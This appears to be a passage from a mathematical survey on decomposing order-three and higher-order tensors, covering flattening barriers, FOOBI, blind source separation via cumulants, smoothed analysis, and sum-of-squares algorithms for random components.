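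For n×n×3 tensors, parameter counting limits uniqueness to ranks of at most 3n²/(2n + 1), or roughly 3n/2. Computer checks by Chiantini and colleagues proved uniqueness below the parameter-counting limit for almost all small formats. For example, almost every 60×60×3 tensor with up to 89 terms has a unique decomposition, so a lack of uniqueness is not the obstacle to recovering it.

The known methods fail when the tensor has only three slices. Koiran's method then has a single commutator, [A₂,A₃], which gives the combined column space of B₂ and B₃ but not the two spaces separately. Sivan's condition requires the ranks along the three indices to add up to at least 2r + 2. Here they add up to at most 2n + 3, so r cannot exceed n.

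With three slices, the Koszul–Young method can still efficiently count the components, up to about 3n/2, since the matrix for q = 3 needs no more than that. But it cannot find them when r > n. Step 2 then produces an r-dimensional space of 2×n matrices. Rank-one 2×n matrices form a set of dimension n + 1 in a space of dimension 2n, so over the complex numbers an r-dimensional subspace meets this set in dimension at least r − n + 1, which is two or more. The subspace therefore contains infinitely many rank-one matrices that are not multiples of each other, and the true products dᵢbᵢᵀ are impossible to tell apart from the rest.

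### Why linear flattenings stop at 2n

The entries of a Koszul–Young flattening M are entries of T, up to sign, so M is linear in T. Kothari and colleagues proved that no linear flattening of their type, which treats two of the indices in the ordinary way, can be additive above n₂ + n₃. Their method is therefore nearly optimal among these flattenings. For arbitrary linear maps from n×n×n tensors to matrices, they proved only that additivity fails above 6n + 2, so the true limit could have been anywhere between 2n and 6n.

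*Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier* (Lovitz, 2026) settled the question in October 2026 with a short argument that no linear flattening can be additive above rank 2n − 2. Lovitz obtained the proofs using the model GPT-6 Astra, then checked and simplified them.

1. Let L be a linear flattening that sends every rank-one tensor to a matrix of rank at most ρ. One can reduce to the case where L(T) is an invertible N×N matrix for some T. Additivity at rank r then requires r ≤ N/ρ.
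2. Write L(T) as the sum of T(i,j,k)·M(i,j,k) over all entries, with fixed matrices M(i,j,k). A suitable change of coordinates makes these matrices balanced, in the sense that the products MM† add up to the identity and so do the products M†M. (Here M† is the conjugate transpose.)
3. Apply L to x⊗y⊗z for random unit vectors x, y and z. The squares of the singular values add up to N/n³ on average. Their fourth powers add up to at most 2N/(n⁴(n + 1)) on average.
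4. A matrix with at most ρ nonzero singular values satisfies (Σσ²)² ≤ ρ·Σσ⁴, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining this with the two averages gives N/ρ ≤ 2n²/(n + 1), which equals 2n − 2 + 2/(n + 1).

For odd n, the largest Koszul–Young flattening (q = n) attains this value exactly. A different linear map could therefore improve on the method of Kothari and colleagues by at most the small amount they lose by keeping q constant.

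In the same paper, Lovitz shows that lower bounds on rank can exceed those from linear flattenings alone. He constructs explicit n×n×n tensors whose border rank is at least 3n − 11n^(3/4), which exceeds 2n once n is above 14,641. The earlier record was slightly more than 2n. His proof restricts the tensor to a small subspace along one index, which contributes about n to the bound, and then applies Koszul flattenings to the restricted tensor, which contributes the other 2n. The proof doesn't give a way to find the tensor's components. Kothari and colleagues had noted the same limitation for an older explicit tensor with rank close to 3n.

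### Flattenings with polynomial entries

A matrix whose entries are quadratic in T looks more promising at first. If T has r terms, such a matrix is a sum of about r²/2 parts, each involving one pair of terms. If the matrix had about n³ rows and each part had bounded rank, the ranks of the parts could conceivably add up until r² is about n³, or r is about n^(3/2). This is roughly the rank that algorithms can handle when the components are random.

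Kothari and colleagues prove a limit for matrices whose entries are homogeneous polynomials of degree d in the entries of an n×n×n tensor. Additivity over the groups of d different terms fails when the tensor has more than 64d²n components, so for a fixed degree the method can reach at most a constant times n. They take this as a sign that generic components may be fundamentally harder to recover than random ones.

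The theorem does not rule out better algorithms. For quadratic entries the bound is 256n, so a quadratic flattening might still detect ranks far above 2n. It is an open question whether any higher-degree flattening does better than Koszul–Young. Additivity is the most convenient way to read the tensor's rank off a matrix, but the rank of a flattening could depend on the rank of T in some other way. An algorithm also need not use flattenings. Commuting extensions are one alternative, although Kothari and colleagues note that they too seem to have a natural limit at 2n. A commuting extension of that size always exists, as the example with blocks Aₖ and −Aₖ shows.

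Work on quadratic flattenings has since begun. In *Nonlinear methods for tensors*, Doležálek and Michałek (2026) combine several copies of T using antisymmetric products, as in the Koszul construction. With two copies, a sum of r terms produces r² pairs, but the r pairs that use the same term twice vanish because the antisymmetric product of a vector with itself is zero. The bound on the flattening's rank is therefore lower than the product of the two copies' ranks would suggest, which makes the test more sensitive.

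Doležálek and Michałek construct a quadratic flattening that avoids a known weakness of linear ones. The equations from linear flattenings hold for all n×n×n tensors that are sums of r rank-one terms or limits of such sums, but they also hold on a larger set, the *cactus variety*. This set includes tensors that come from clusters of infinitely close points that are not limits of r separate points. Once r reaches a certain multiple of n, the cactus variety contains every tensor, so linear flattenings provide no equations from that point on. For every n ≥ 14, the quadratic flattening gives equations that hold for all tensors of border rank at most n but fail on part of the corresponding cactus variety. At n = 14 these equations have degree 4,370 in 2,744 variables, though a computer can evaluate them quickly as determinants.

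The theorem offers a new kind of method but so far not a higher rank, since it concerns border rank n and linear flattenings can already detect twice that. A follow-up, *Geometric and homological interpretations of tensor flattenings* (2026), studies a broader family of nonlinear flattenings that includes the Koszul and Young constructions. Neither paper gives a decomposition algorithm, and the highest rank at which an algorithm is proven to work for generic components of order three is still just under 2n.

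## Why do tensors of order four and higher allow many more components?

For generic tensors of order three, the known guarantees cover just under 2n components. Adding a fourth index raises the limit from a multiple of n to a multiple of n². At n = 100, Sivan's guarantee for order three covers 149 components, while one algorithm for order four provably handles 2,450.

The reason lies in the flattenings. An n×n×n tensor flattens only into n×n² matrices, whose rank is at most n. An n×n×n×n tensor with terms a⊗b⊗c⊗d also has a square flattening, which pairs the first index with the second and the third with the fourth:

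M = Σ (aᵢ⊗bᵢ)(cᵢ⊗dᵢ)ᵀ.

The matrix M has n² rows and n² columns. When r ≤ n², for almost all choices of components, the r vectors aᵢ⊗bᵢ are linearly independent, and so are the r vectors cᵢ⊗dᵢ, so M has rank exactly r. If the terms are symmetric, a⊗a has only n(n+1)/2 different entries, so the limit on r drops to n(n+1)/2.

The flattening also makes it easy to write down tensors of high rank. If M is the identity matrix, the tensor has rank at least n², whereas the explicit order-three tensors from the previous section reach a rank of only about 3n.

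But M is still a matrix, so the rotation problem prevents us from reading the components off its decomposition. We can get around this either by using a fifth index or by using the fact that the columns we want are products.

### Using a fifth index

Grouping the indices of an order-five tensor, as for Kruskal's condition, gives an n²×n²×n array with terms (a⊗b)⊗(c⊗d)⊗e. Simultaneous diagonalization applies even when r is much larger than n, the length of the third side, because it requires linear independence only among the vectors a⊗b and among the vectors c⊗d.

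The algorithm returns the products aᵢ⊗bᵢ. Each product can be rearranged as the n×n matrix aᵢbᵢᵀ, whose leading singular vectors are aᵢ and bᵢ. This works for almost all choices of components up to r = n², or 100 components in ten dimensions. Sivan's algorithm, applied to the same array, works for slightly larger r.

Each further pair of indices multiplies the limit by n, so a tensor of order 2k + 1 allows n^k components. But higher-order tensors are also much larger. At n = 100, a tensor of order five has ten billion entries. Janzamin and colleagues warn that estimating high-order tensors from data often takes too many samples and too much computing time. That makes order four attractive, even though its indices form two pairs with none left over.

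### FOOBI

*Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures* (De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso, 2007) gave an algorithm for order four called FOOBI ("fourth-order-only blind identification"), based on an idea Cardoso proposed in 1991. For a symmetric tensor Σ λᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, the algorithm works as follows.

1. *Take the column space.* Flatten the tensor into M and read each column as an n×n matrix. The column space is then the r-dimensional space spanned by the unknown matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. Choose any basis B₁, …, Bᵣ of it.
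2. *Impose the equations for rank one.* Every matrix in the space has the form X = y₁B₁ + … + yᵣBᵣ. It has rank at most one exactly when all its 2×2 minors, such as X₁₁X₂₂ − X₁₂X₂₁, are zero. Each minor gives a quadratic equation in the numbers y.
3. *Make the equations linear.* Replace every product yₛyₜ by a new unknown Yₛₜ. The minors are now linear equations for a symmetric r×r matrix Y. Each component supplies one solution Y = yyᵀ, where y holds the coordinates of aaᵀ in the chosen basis. The method works if these r solutions span all the others.
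4. *Diagonalize.* Pick two solutions at random. Both are combinations of the same r matrices yyᵀ, so simultaneous diagonalization finds the vectors y.
5. *Go back.* Each y gives a matrix X that is a multiple of aaᵀ, and the leading eigenvector of X is a. The weights λ then come from linear equations.

Steps 1 and 3 both produce a space spanned by unknown rank-one matrices, but, as Janzamin and colleagues explain, the matrices differ in size. In step 1 they are n×n and there are more than n of them, so the vectors a cannot be independent. In step 3 they are r×r, and the r vectors y are independent because they are the coordinates of r independent matrices. The procedure has therefore turned the overcomplete problem into an ordinary one in a larger space.

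An example small enough for paper is

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ + (x₁+x₂+x₃)⁴.

With cubes in place of fourth powers, the same four vectors have infinitely many rivals. Here the column space consists of the symmetric matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal:

```
p  s  s
s  q  s
s  s  t
```

The minors vanish when the six products pq, pt, qt, ps, qs and ts are all equal to s². Listing the coordinates in the order p, q, t, s, we get

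```
Y  =   *  w  w  w
       w  *  w  w
       w  w  *  w
       w  w  w  w
```

where w and the three starred entries are free. The solutions therefore form a four-dimensional space, and there are four components, as required. Every such Y is a combination of the all-ones matrix and the three matrices with a single 1 in a starred position. Diagonalization returns the vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). If we put these numbers back in place of p, q, t and s, we get aaᵀ for the four original vectors.

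### A false lemma and its repair

Counting equations and unknowns suggests how many components FOOBI can handle. The matrix Y has r(r+1)/2 unknown entries and the solution space should have dimension r, so the minors must give r(r−1)/2 independent equations. A symmetric n×n matrix has n²(n²−1)/12 independent minors. The example needs six equations and has exactly six. For large n, the count would allow r up to about 0.41n².

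Having enough equations by count may not suffice, because some of the equations that come from a particular space might be redundant. The original guarantee relied on a lemma from a 2006 paper by De Lathauwer to rule this out. The lemma stated, roughly, that products of generic vectors avoid any fixed subspace W whenever the dimensions allow it. Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022) showed in *Computing linear sections of varieties* that the lemma is false.

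In the counterexample, U is a three-dimensional subspace of four-dimensional space, and W is the 9-dimensional span of all products u⊗u′ of vectors from U. Four generic vectors v₁, …, v₄ give six products vᵢ⊗vⱼ with i < j. Since 9 + 6 is less than 16, the lemma would imply that the span of these six products meets W only at zero. But the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ contains a nonzero vector u in U, and the plane spanned by v₃ and v₄ contains a nonzero vector u′ in U, so the nonzero product u⊗u′ lies in both W and the span of the six products.

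The algorithm itself was sound, and only the claim about how often it succeeds had lost its proof. Johnston and colleagues proved a new guarantee by induction on the degree of the equations. For almost all components, the method finds the decomposition and certifies that it is unique if

- r ≤ (n−1)²/4 for terms a⊗b⊗c⊗d;
- r ≤ n(n−1)/6 for symmetric terms.

In both cases, the bound is the number of independent minors divided by the dimension of the space of matrices. For symmetric tensors, earlier work on smoothed components had already given guarantees for ranks of this order of magnitude, using other methods. For even-order tensors without symmetry, Johnston and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee for ranks that grow like n².

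The new bounds are probably far from the true limits. At n = 3, the symmetric bound allows only one component, but FOOBI succeeds on the example above, which has four. As with the tangency test, this one success proves that FOOBI works for almost every sum of four fourth powers in three variables, and similar examples could extend the range for any other small n.

Even on an unlucky input, the algorithm outputs either "Fail" or a list of rank-one matrices with a proof that the space contains no others. The analysis assumes exact arithmetic.

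Johnston and colleagues also generalised the method well beyond rank-one matrices. Given a subspace and any set of vectors defined by homogeneous equations of degree d, their algorithm looks for members of the set that lie in the subspace. It replaces products of d coordinates with new unknowns, as FOOBI does with d = 2. For fixed d and generic subspaces of small enough dimension, it finds all such members in polynomial time, provided that the set is not a union of smaller sets of this kind and no equation of degree d − 1 holds on all of it. Some assumption about the subspace is unavoidable, because finding a rank-one matrix in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard.

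The same problem arises in quantum theory, where rank-one matrices describe unentangled pairs of particles. A subspace that contains no rank-one matrices is called an *entangled subspace*, and the algorithm can certify that a generic subspace is entangled if its dimension is at most (n−1)²/4. The order-three method of Kothari and colleagues uses the same algorithm to extract rank-one matrices.

For tensors of order six, one can group the indices into two triples and look for rank-one tensors in a space of n×n×n arrays. The equations are again quadratic, and the bound becomes (n³+1)/2 − (n+1)³/8. The next table compares the orders for terms without symmetry.

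| Order | Method | Guaranteed rank at n = 10 | Guaranteed rank at n = 100 | Ceiling for uniqueness at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sivan | 14 | 149 | 35.7 |
| 4 | FOOBI | 20 | 2,450 | 270.3 |
| 5 | Grouping | 100 | 10,000 | 2,173.9 |
| 6 | FOOBI on triples | 334 | 371,212 | 18,181.8 |
| 7 | Grouping | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 156,250 |

Higher-order tensors can have many more components and still decompose uniquely, but the gap between that number and the number these algorithms can recover also widens. For order k, the uniqueness limit grows like n^(k−1)/k, while a flattening that only groups indices has rank at most n^⌊k/2⌋. If an order-four tensor has more than n² generic components, its flattening M has full rank. The column space of M is then the whole space, which contains every rank-one matrix, so it cannot be used to identify the ones that come from the components.

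### Separating more sources than sensors

FOOBI came out of signal processing. Suppose that r people talk at once and n microphones record them. If sⱼ is the signal of speaker j and the vector aⱼ holds the strengths with which it reaches the microphones, the recording at each moment is

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sᵣaᵣ.

The task is to find the vectors aⱼ from the recordings alone, assuming only that the speakers' signals are independent. Engineers call this *blind identification*, and call the mixture *underdetermined* when there are more sources than sensors.

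The covariance matrix of the recordings is a weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, so it suffers from the rotation problem. Fourth-order statistics do better. The *kurtosis* of a random quantity s with mean zero is

κ(s) = E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])²,

where E denotes the average. For independent s and t, the average of (s+t)⁴ is E[s⁴] + 6E[s²]E[t²] + E[t⁴]. Three times the square of E[(s+t)²] contains the same mixed term, so the subtraction removes it and κ(s+t) = κ(s) + κ(t). Multiplying s by a constant c multiplies the kurtosis by c⁴.

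Now combine the microphones with weights u. The combined signal is the sum of the sources sⱼ, each multiplied by ⟨aⱼ,u⟩, and its kurtosis is

κ(s₁)⟨a₁,u⟩⁴ + … + κ(sᵣ)⟨aᵣ,u⟩⁴.

This is a polynomial of degree four in u, written as a sum of fourth powers. The corresponding symmetric tensor is the *fourth cumulant* of the recordings. One can estimate its entries by averaging products of two and of four microphone signals, without knowing anything about the speakers. Decomposing the tensor gives the vectors aⱼ up to scaling. De Lathauwer and colleagues describe the number of sources this can handle as roughly quadratic in the number of sensors.

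A source whose kurtosis is zero contributes nothing to the tensor. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) lists the kurtosis of some common distributions with variance one: 0 for the normal distribution, −1.2 for the uniform and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. This method therefore cannot detect normally distributed sources. Finding the vectors aⱼ also does not immediately recover what each person said, because at each moment there are still r unknown signals and only n measurements.

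The same approach extends to higher orders. Albera, Comon and colleagues used sixth-order statistics in *Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures Based on the Hexacovariance*. They were surprised that the method worked well, because estimates of these statistics vary a lot from sample to sample. They attribute this to the problem being well conditioned, meaning that errors in the tensor are not amplified much in the recovered components.

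### Smoothed analysis

An estimated cumulant always contains errors, so signal processing needs a recovery guarantee that tolerates them. For the order-five method, such a guarantee depends on how far the vectors aᵢ⊗bᵢ are from linear dependence, usually measured by the smallest singular value of the matrix with these vectors as columns. This singular value is nonzero for generic components, but it could still be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

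Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013) introduced the smoothed setting to deal with this in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*. They proved that after random noise perturbs vectors chosen by an adversary, their products are very likely to be linearly independent by a margin that is at worst polynomially small in n and the perturbation size ρ. The decomposition can therefore tolerate a polynomially small error in the tensor, and a polynomial number of samples is enough to estimate the tensor to that accuracy.

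To see why noise helps, consider the first product a₁⊗b₁ and the span of all the others. Let G be an n×n matrix of norm one that is orthogonal to that span. The distance from a₁⊗b₁ to the span is then at least |a₁ᵀGb₁|. With noise g and h, this number becomes

|(a₁+g)ᵀ G (b₁+h)|.

The adversary chose a₁ and b₁, and G depends only on the other terms, so none of the three depends on g or h. The expression inside the bars is a polynomial in Gaussian noise, and such a polynomial is rarely very close to zero.

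With only one G, knowing that the number is seldom small is not enough, because the bound has to hold for all r terms at once. But for r ≤ n²/2, the matrices G form a space of dimension more than n²/2, and the distance is small only if the number is small for every G of norm one in that space. The hard part of the proof is showing that this almost never happens, even though all these values depend on just 2n random numbers. Vijayaraghavan points out that perturbing every entry of the tensor separately would supply far more randomness, but that this version of the problem is unlikely to be easy, since an algorithm for it would probably also give good approximations for worst-case tensors.

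A spiteful adversary shows why the margin must shrink with ρ. Let all the vectors aᵢ equal a and all the bᵢ equal b, so that every product is the same before the noise arrives. Afterwards each one is

a⊗b + a⊗hᵢ + gᵢ⊗b + gᵢ⊗hᵢ.

The first three parts lie in a space of only 2n − 1 dimensions, so with more than 2n − 1 terms, some combination of the products cancels those parts and leaves only noise times noise, which has size about ρ². At ρ = 0.01, the margin is at most about one part in ten thousand, before any loss that comes from n.

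*Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018) extends the result to discrete perturbations, which matter in settings where the vectors consist of zeros and ones, so adding Gaussian noise would make no sense.

According to *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016), Bhaskara and colleagues had covered smoothed vectors at order five up to rank n²/2, but no similar result existed at order four, even for rank n^1.01. That paper, by Ma, Shi and Steurer, provided one using a sum-of-squares method, which relies on large and slow optimisation problems. Hopkins, Schramm and Shi (2019) then replaced the optimisation with ordinary linear algebra in *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*. Their algorithm also handles ranks on the order of n², and it tolerates any error, even one chosen by an adversary, whose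 flattening has a small enough spectral norm (largest singular value).

*Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) proves that FOOBI is also stable for smoothed components and extends the algorithm to every even order 2k, up to rank c·n^k for some constant c. The best earlier result of this kind for general even orders reached only rank n^(k−1). The permitted error is polynomial in 1/n, ρ and the desired accuracy. It can still be very small at realistic sizes, so theorems like this rule out catastrophic instability but don't establish how many samples a practitioner needs.

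### The subspace power method

FOOBI has to solve a linear system with about r²/2 unknowns, which takes a lot of computation when r is in the thousands. Joe Kileel and João Pereira's *subspace power method* for symmetric tensors starts from the same column space but searches it for one rank-one element at a time.

The method projects a candidate xxᵀ, with x of length one, onto the column space. The projection has length at most one, and exactly one only if xxᵀ already lies in the space, so the components are the points where the projected length is largest. In the example with four fourth powers, projecting replaces the three products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ by their average. The length stays at one only if the three products were already equal. That happens when two of the coordinates are zero or when all three are equal, which gives back the four components.

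Wang, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors*, extended the method to tensors of every symmetry type.

1. Flatten the tensor and compute an orthonormal basis of the column space. For noisy data, keep only the directions with the r largest singular values.
2. Start from random vectors and improve them one after another, each time choosing the vector that fits best while the others stay fixed. Accept the result if the projected length is close to one.
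3. Fill in the vectors that this flattening does not show. For terms a⊗b⊗c⊗d, the first flattening gives a and b. A second one, which pairs a with c, then gives c, and d follows.
4. Subtract the finished term with the one weight that lowers the rank of the flattening by one, and repeat.

For order-four tensors without symmetry, this method can work up to rank (n−1)², four times as far as the guarantee for FOOBI, but success is not guaranteed up to that rank. Up to (n−1)², the only rank-one matrices in the column space of a generic tensor are the right ones, so any point of length one is a true component. However, the convergence proof shows only that the iteration settles at a critical point, which may have a length below one, and there is no bound on the number of restarts. In one small test on a 3×3×3 tensor of rank three, all 10,000 starting points led to a true component.

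At order three the extra reach disappears. For both n×n×n tensors and the partially symmetric format a⊗a⊗b with equal sides, the maximum is n.

Wang and colleagues tested one overcomplete case, with terms a⊗a⊗a⊗a⊗b where a has length 25 and b has length 10. They built each tensor from 50 random terms and added noise with 1% of the tensor's norm. Across 40 such tensors, their method was faster and more accurate than the three standard optimisation methods they compared it with. Their formula allows up to 325 terms for the flattening they used, so 50 terms is far below the limit. Their largest experiment used a 500×500×500 tensor of rank 400, which is not overcomplete. Their method took 164 seconds, while a competitor based on simultaneous matrix decomposition took 1,938 seconds and had a slightly smaller error.

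### Moment matrix extension

In *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025) revisited the extended Hankel matrix method of Brachat, Comon, Mourrain and Tsigaridas. The method can be very slow because finding the matrix's unknown entries usually requires solving nonlinear polynomial equations. Shi and colleagues asked when those entries can be found by solving only linear equations.

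Take a symmetric tensor of order four with side length n and r components, and scale each component so that its first coordinate is 1. Each entry of the tensor is then a *moment*, a weighted sum over the components of a monomial of degree at most four in the other coordinates. Arrange the moments in a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to monomials of degree at most two, where each entry is the moment of the product of its row and column monomials. This matrix has rank r. Choose r monomials whose rows and columns form an invertible block H, and let Hⱼ be the block obtained by multiplying each product by the coordinate xⱼ before taking its moment. The matrices HⱼH⁻¹ all have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are the j-th coordinates of the components.

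If r ≤ n, one can usually choose monomials of degree at most one. The tensor then contains every entry of Hⱼ, and the procedure amounts to simultaneous diagonalization. For larger r, some of the chosen monomials have degree two. The product of two of these with xⱼ has degree five, and a tensor of order four has no such entries, so the corresponding entries of Hⱼ are unknowns. The requirement that the matrices HⱼH⁻¹ commute gives linear and quadratic equations for them.

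Shi and colleagues proved that linear equations suffice for generic tensors of rank up to 2n − 1. This bound is higher than Johnston and colleagues' n(n−1)/6 for side lengths up to 12, and lower from 13 on. Shi and colleagues conjecture that their method works for ranks up to a constant multiple of n², with a larger constant than earlier algorithms, and they confirmed this by computer for side lengths from 3 to 18.

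Unlike FOOBI, moment matrix extension can succeed even when a tensor has many decompositions. Its success depends on the smallest k for which the vectors a⊗…⊗a, with k factors, are linearly independent. The method can work if this k is small compared with the order of the tensor. For example, a single monomial usually has infinitely many shortest decompositions, and the algorithm describes the whole family.

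## How much further can algorithms go when the components are random?

If the components of an order-three tensor are random, polynomial-time algorithms can decompose it at ranks close to n^(3/2), well beyond the 2n known for generic components. At n = 1,000, n^(3/2) is about 31,600. Most of these results concern symmetric tensors T = Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ whose components aᵢ are independent random unit vectors, either uniform on the sphere or with entries ±1/√n.

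### Peaks of a cubic polynomial

The inner product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions is about 1/√n in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. At n = 1,000 that is about 0.03, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The algorithms use this fact through the polynomial

T(x,x,x) = ⟨a₁,x⟩³ + ⟨a₂,x⟩³ + … + ⟨aᵣ,x⟩³

on unit vectors x. At the component a₁, the first term is 1 and the others are interference. Each interference term is about n^(−3/2) in size, and because the signs are random, the r − 1 terms mostly cancel. With 20,000 components in 1,000 dimensions, they typically add up to about 0.017. A random x far from every component also gives a value of about 0.017. The polynomial therefore has a peak of height close to 1 at each component and is almost flat in most other directions.

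Some directions far from every component have unusually high values, because the sphere contains exponentially many different directions. By a rough estimate, the highest of these false peaks is about √r/n, which is small when r is well below n². With unlimited computing time, searching the whole sphere could therefore find the components up to ranks of the same order as the uniqueness limit.

Generic components need not produce such peaks. Suppose every component is (e + bᵢ)/√2, where e is a fixed unit vector and the bᵢ are random. Any two components then have an inner product of about 1/2, and the interference at a₁ is about r/8. The highest peak is near e, which is not a component. A small perturbation barely changes these values, so smoothed components can behave the same way.

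### Power iteration

The simplest way to climb a peak is *power iteration*. Start from a unit vector x, replace it with

Σ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩² aᵢ,

rescale the result to length one, and repeat. One can compute this vector without knowing the components, by inserting x for two of the three indices of T.

Suppose x has inner product c with a₁ and is otherwise random. In the new vector, a₁ has weight c². The other components have weights of about 1/n and point in unrelated directions, so their sum has length about √r/n. Ignoring constants, the inner product with a₁ after rescaling is c²/(√r/n) until it gets close to 1. This is larger than c only if c is larger than √r/n. In that case, convergence is very fast because every step squares the ratio of c to √r/n.

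Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014) proved this in *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* for ranks that grow more slowly than n^1.5. If the starting vector's inner product with some component exceeds √r/n by a factor of a small power of n, then about log log n steps bring it close to that component. The calculation above is justified only for the first step, because afterwards x depends on the components. They track this dependence and show that enough randomness remains to repeat the argument.

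The difficulty is finding a good starting vector. A random vector has an inner product of about 1/√n with a typical component, and its inner product with the nearest component is larger by only a logarithmic factor. These inner products exceed √r/n only while r is at most about n.

Some applications provide better starting vectors. In a mixture model, each data point is one of the unknown centres plus noise, so Anandkumar and colleagues start from the data points themselves. When r = n, the noise can be almost √n times as long as the centre. When only the tensor is available, their paper *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates* (2014) proposes starting from the leading singular vectors of random combinations of slices. This works up to r = βn for any constant β, but the running time grows exponentially with β.

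### Where the limit near n^(3/2) comes from

In *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms*, Ge and Ma (2015) showed how to decompose the tensor without a good starting vector. Their method depends on a proof that T(x,x,x) is never much larger than 1 on the unit sphere. The proof has to be simple enough for an algorithm to use, which is why it stops working near rank n^(3/2).

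The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. T(x,x,x) is the inner product of x with the vector Σ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩² aᵢ from power iteration, so its square is at most the squared length of that vector:

T(x,x,x)² ≤ Σ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴ + Σ ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩² ⟨aⱼ,x⟩²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j. The first sum is at most slightly more than 1 for these ranks. The second contains the interference. It has degree four in x, so one can write it as yᵀMy, where y = x⊗x and M is an n²×n² matrix. If M has a small spectral norm, the interference is small for every x at once.

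There is more than one such matrix. The obvious choice pairs aᵢ⊗aᵢ with aⱼ⊗aⱼ, but its norm is far too large. Ge and Ma instead use

M = Σ ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩ (aᵢ⊗aⱼ)(aᵢ⊗aⱼ)ᵀ,

which gives the same polynomial in x.

The terms of M partly cancel because their factors ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩ have random signs, so the size of the norm is determined by the sum of the squares of the terms. That sum is about r²/n³ times the identity, and its square root gives a norm of about r/n^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore useful up to r ≈ n^(3/2). Without cancellation, the range would be smaller. The terms without these factors add up to roughly (r/n)² times the identity, so if every factor were +1/√n, the norm would be r²/n^(5/2), which is below 1 only up to r = n^1.25, or about 5,600 at n = 1,000.

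The signs of the inner products are not independent, so the cancellation needs proof. Ge and Ma multiply every aᵢ by a random sign σᵢ, which leaves the distribution of M unchanged and gives each term a factor σᵢσⱼ. A decoupling inequality then lets them replace σⱼ with an independent sign τⱼ, which weakens the bound by a constant factor. After that, standard bounds for sums of independent random matrices apply.

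The spectral norm bounds yᵀMy for every vector y with n² entries, but only vectors of the form x⊗x matter. By the rough estimate for false peaks, the interference at those vectors stays small until r is about n². When r is between n^(3/2) and n², the components are probably still the highest peaks, but the spectral norm bound no longer proves it.

### Sum-of-squares relaxations

Maximising a cubic polynomial over the unit sphere is hard in general. A *sum-of-squares relaxation* replaces it with an easier problem. Instead of a single vector x, it looks for a table of numbers that could be the averages of x₁, x₁x₂, x₁²x₃ and all other monomials up to some degree d, if x were drawn from a probability distribution on the sphere. The table has to pass three tests:

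- The average of the constant 1 is 1.
- The average of q(x)² is at least zero for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2.
- The average of (‖x‖² − 1)·q(x) is zero for every polynomial q of degree at most d − 2.

A table that passes these tests is called a *pseudo-expectation*. It may not come from any actual distribution, because the tests only involve polynomials of limited degree. But the average of T(x,x,x) is a linear function of the table, and standard convex optimisation methods can maximise it in time n^O(d).

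An inequality holds for all these tables if it has a sum-of-squares proof. For example, 2x₁x₂ ≤ x₁² + x₂² holds because the difference is (x₁ − x₂)², and the second test requires the average of that square to be nonnegative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound from the norm of M also have such proofs. Ge and Ma show that degree 12 is enough for the whole argument, so a polynomial-time algorithm can certify that T(x,x,x) exceeds 1 by at most a small amount. The algorithm is still impractical for large n, since at n = 1,000 there are more than 10²⁷ monomials of degree up to 12.

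To find the components, Ge and Ma use tables of degree about log n.

1. Compute a table for which T(x,x,x) is at least 1 − 1/log n and x is far from every component found so far.
2. For such a table, some component aᵢ must have an unusually large average of ⟨aᵢ,x⟩^k, where k is about log n. The proof first bounds the sum of these averages over all components, then picks the largest one. This loses a factor of r, which is harmless for such high powers.
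3. An earlier algorithm by Barak, Kelner and Steurer uses the table to produce a vector close to aᵢ.
4. Add this vector to the list and repeat until all r components are on it.

The method outputs estimates within distance 0.1 of the true components, which iterative updates can then refine. It works when the number of components is at most n^(3/2) divided by a power of log n. Its running time is n^O(log n), which is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

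*Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* reached the same rank in polynomial time. Grouping indices would be enough to decompose an order-five or order-six tensor with the same components. Ma, Shi and Steurer have only the order-three tensor, so they use the sum-of-squares relaxation to fill in the missing higher-order entries, which they call "hallucinating" them. They then run simultaneous diagonalization on the resulting tensor. An extra constraint, which acts like a high-entropy requirement, keeps this tensor from concentrating on a few directions.

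Their algorithm also recovers the components approximately when the tensor is noisy, if the n×n² flattening of the error has a spectral norm well below 1, the length of a single component.

### A fast spectral algorithm

That algorithm has a running time of (rn)^C with C at least 12, according to Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022) in *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*. For 20,000 components in 1,000 dimensions, this is more than 10⁸⁷ operations. Ding and colleagues consider the algorithm virtually impossible to use in practice.

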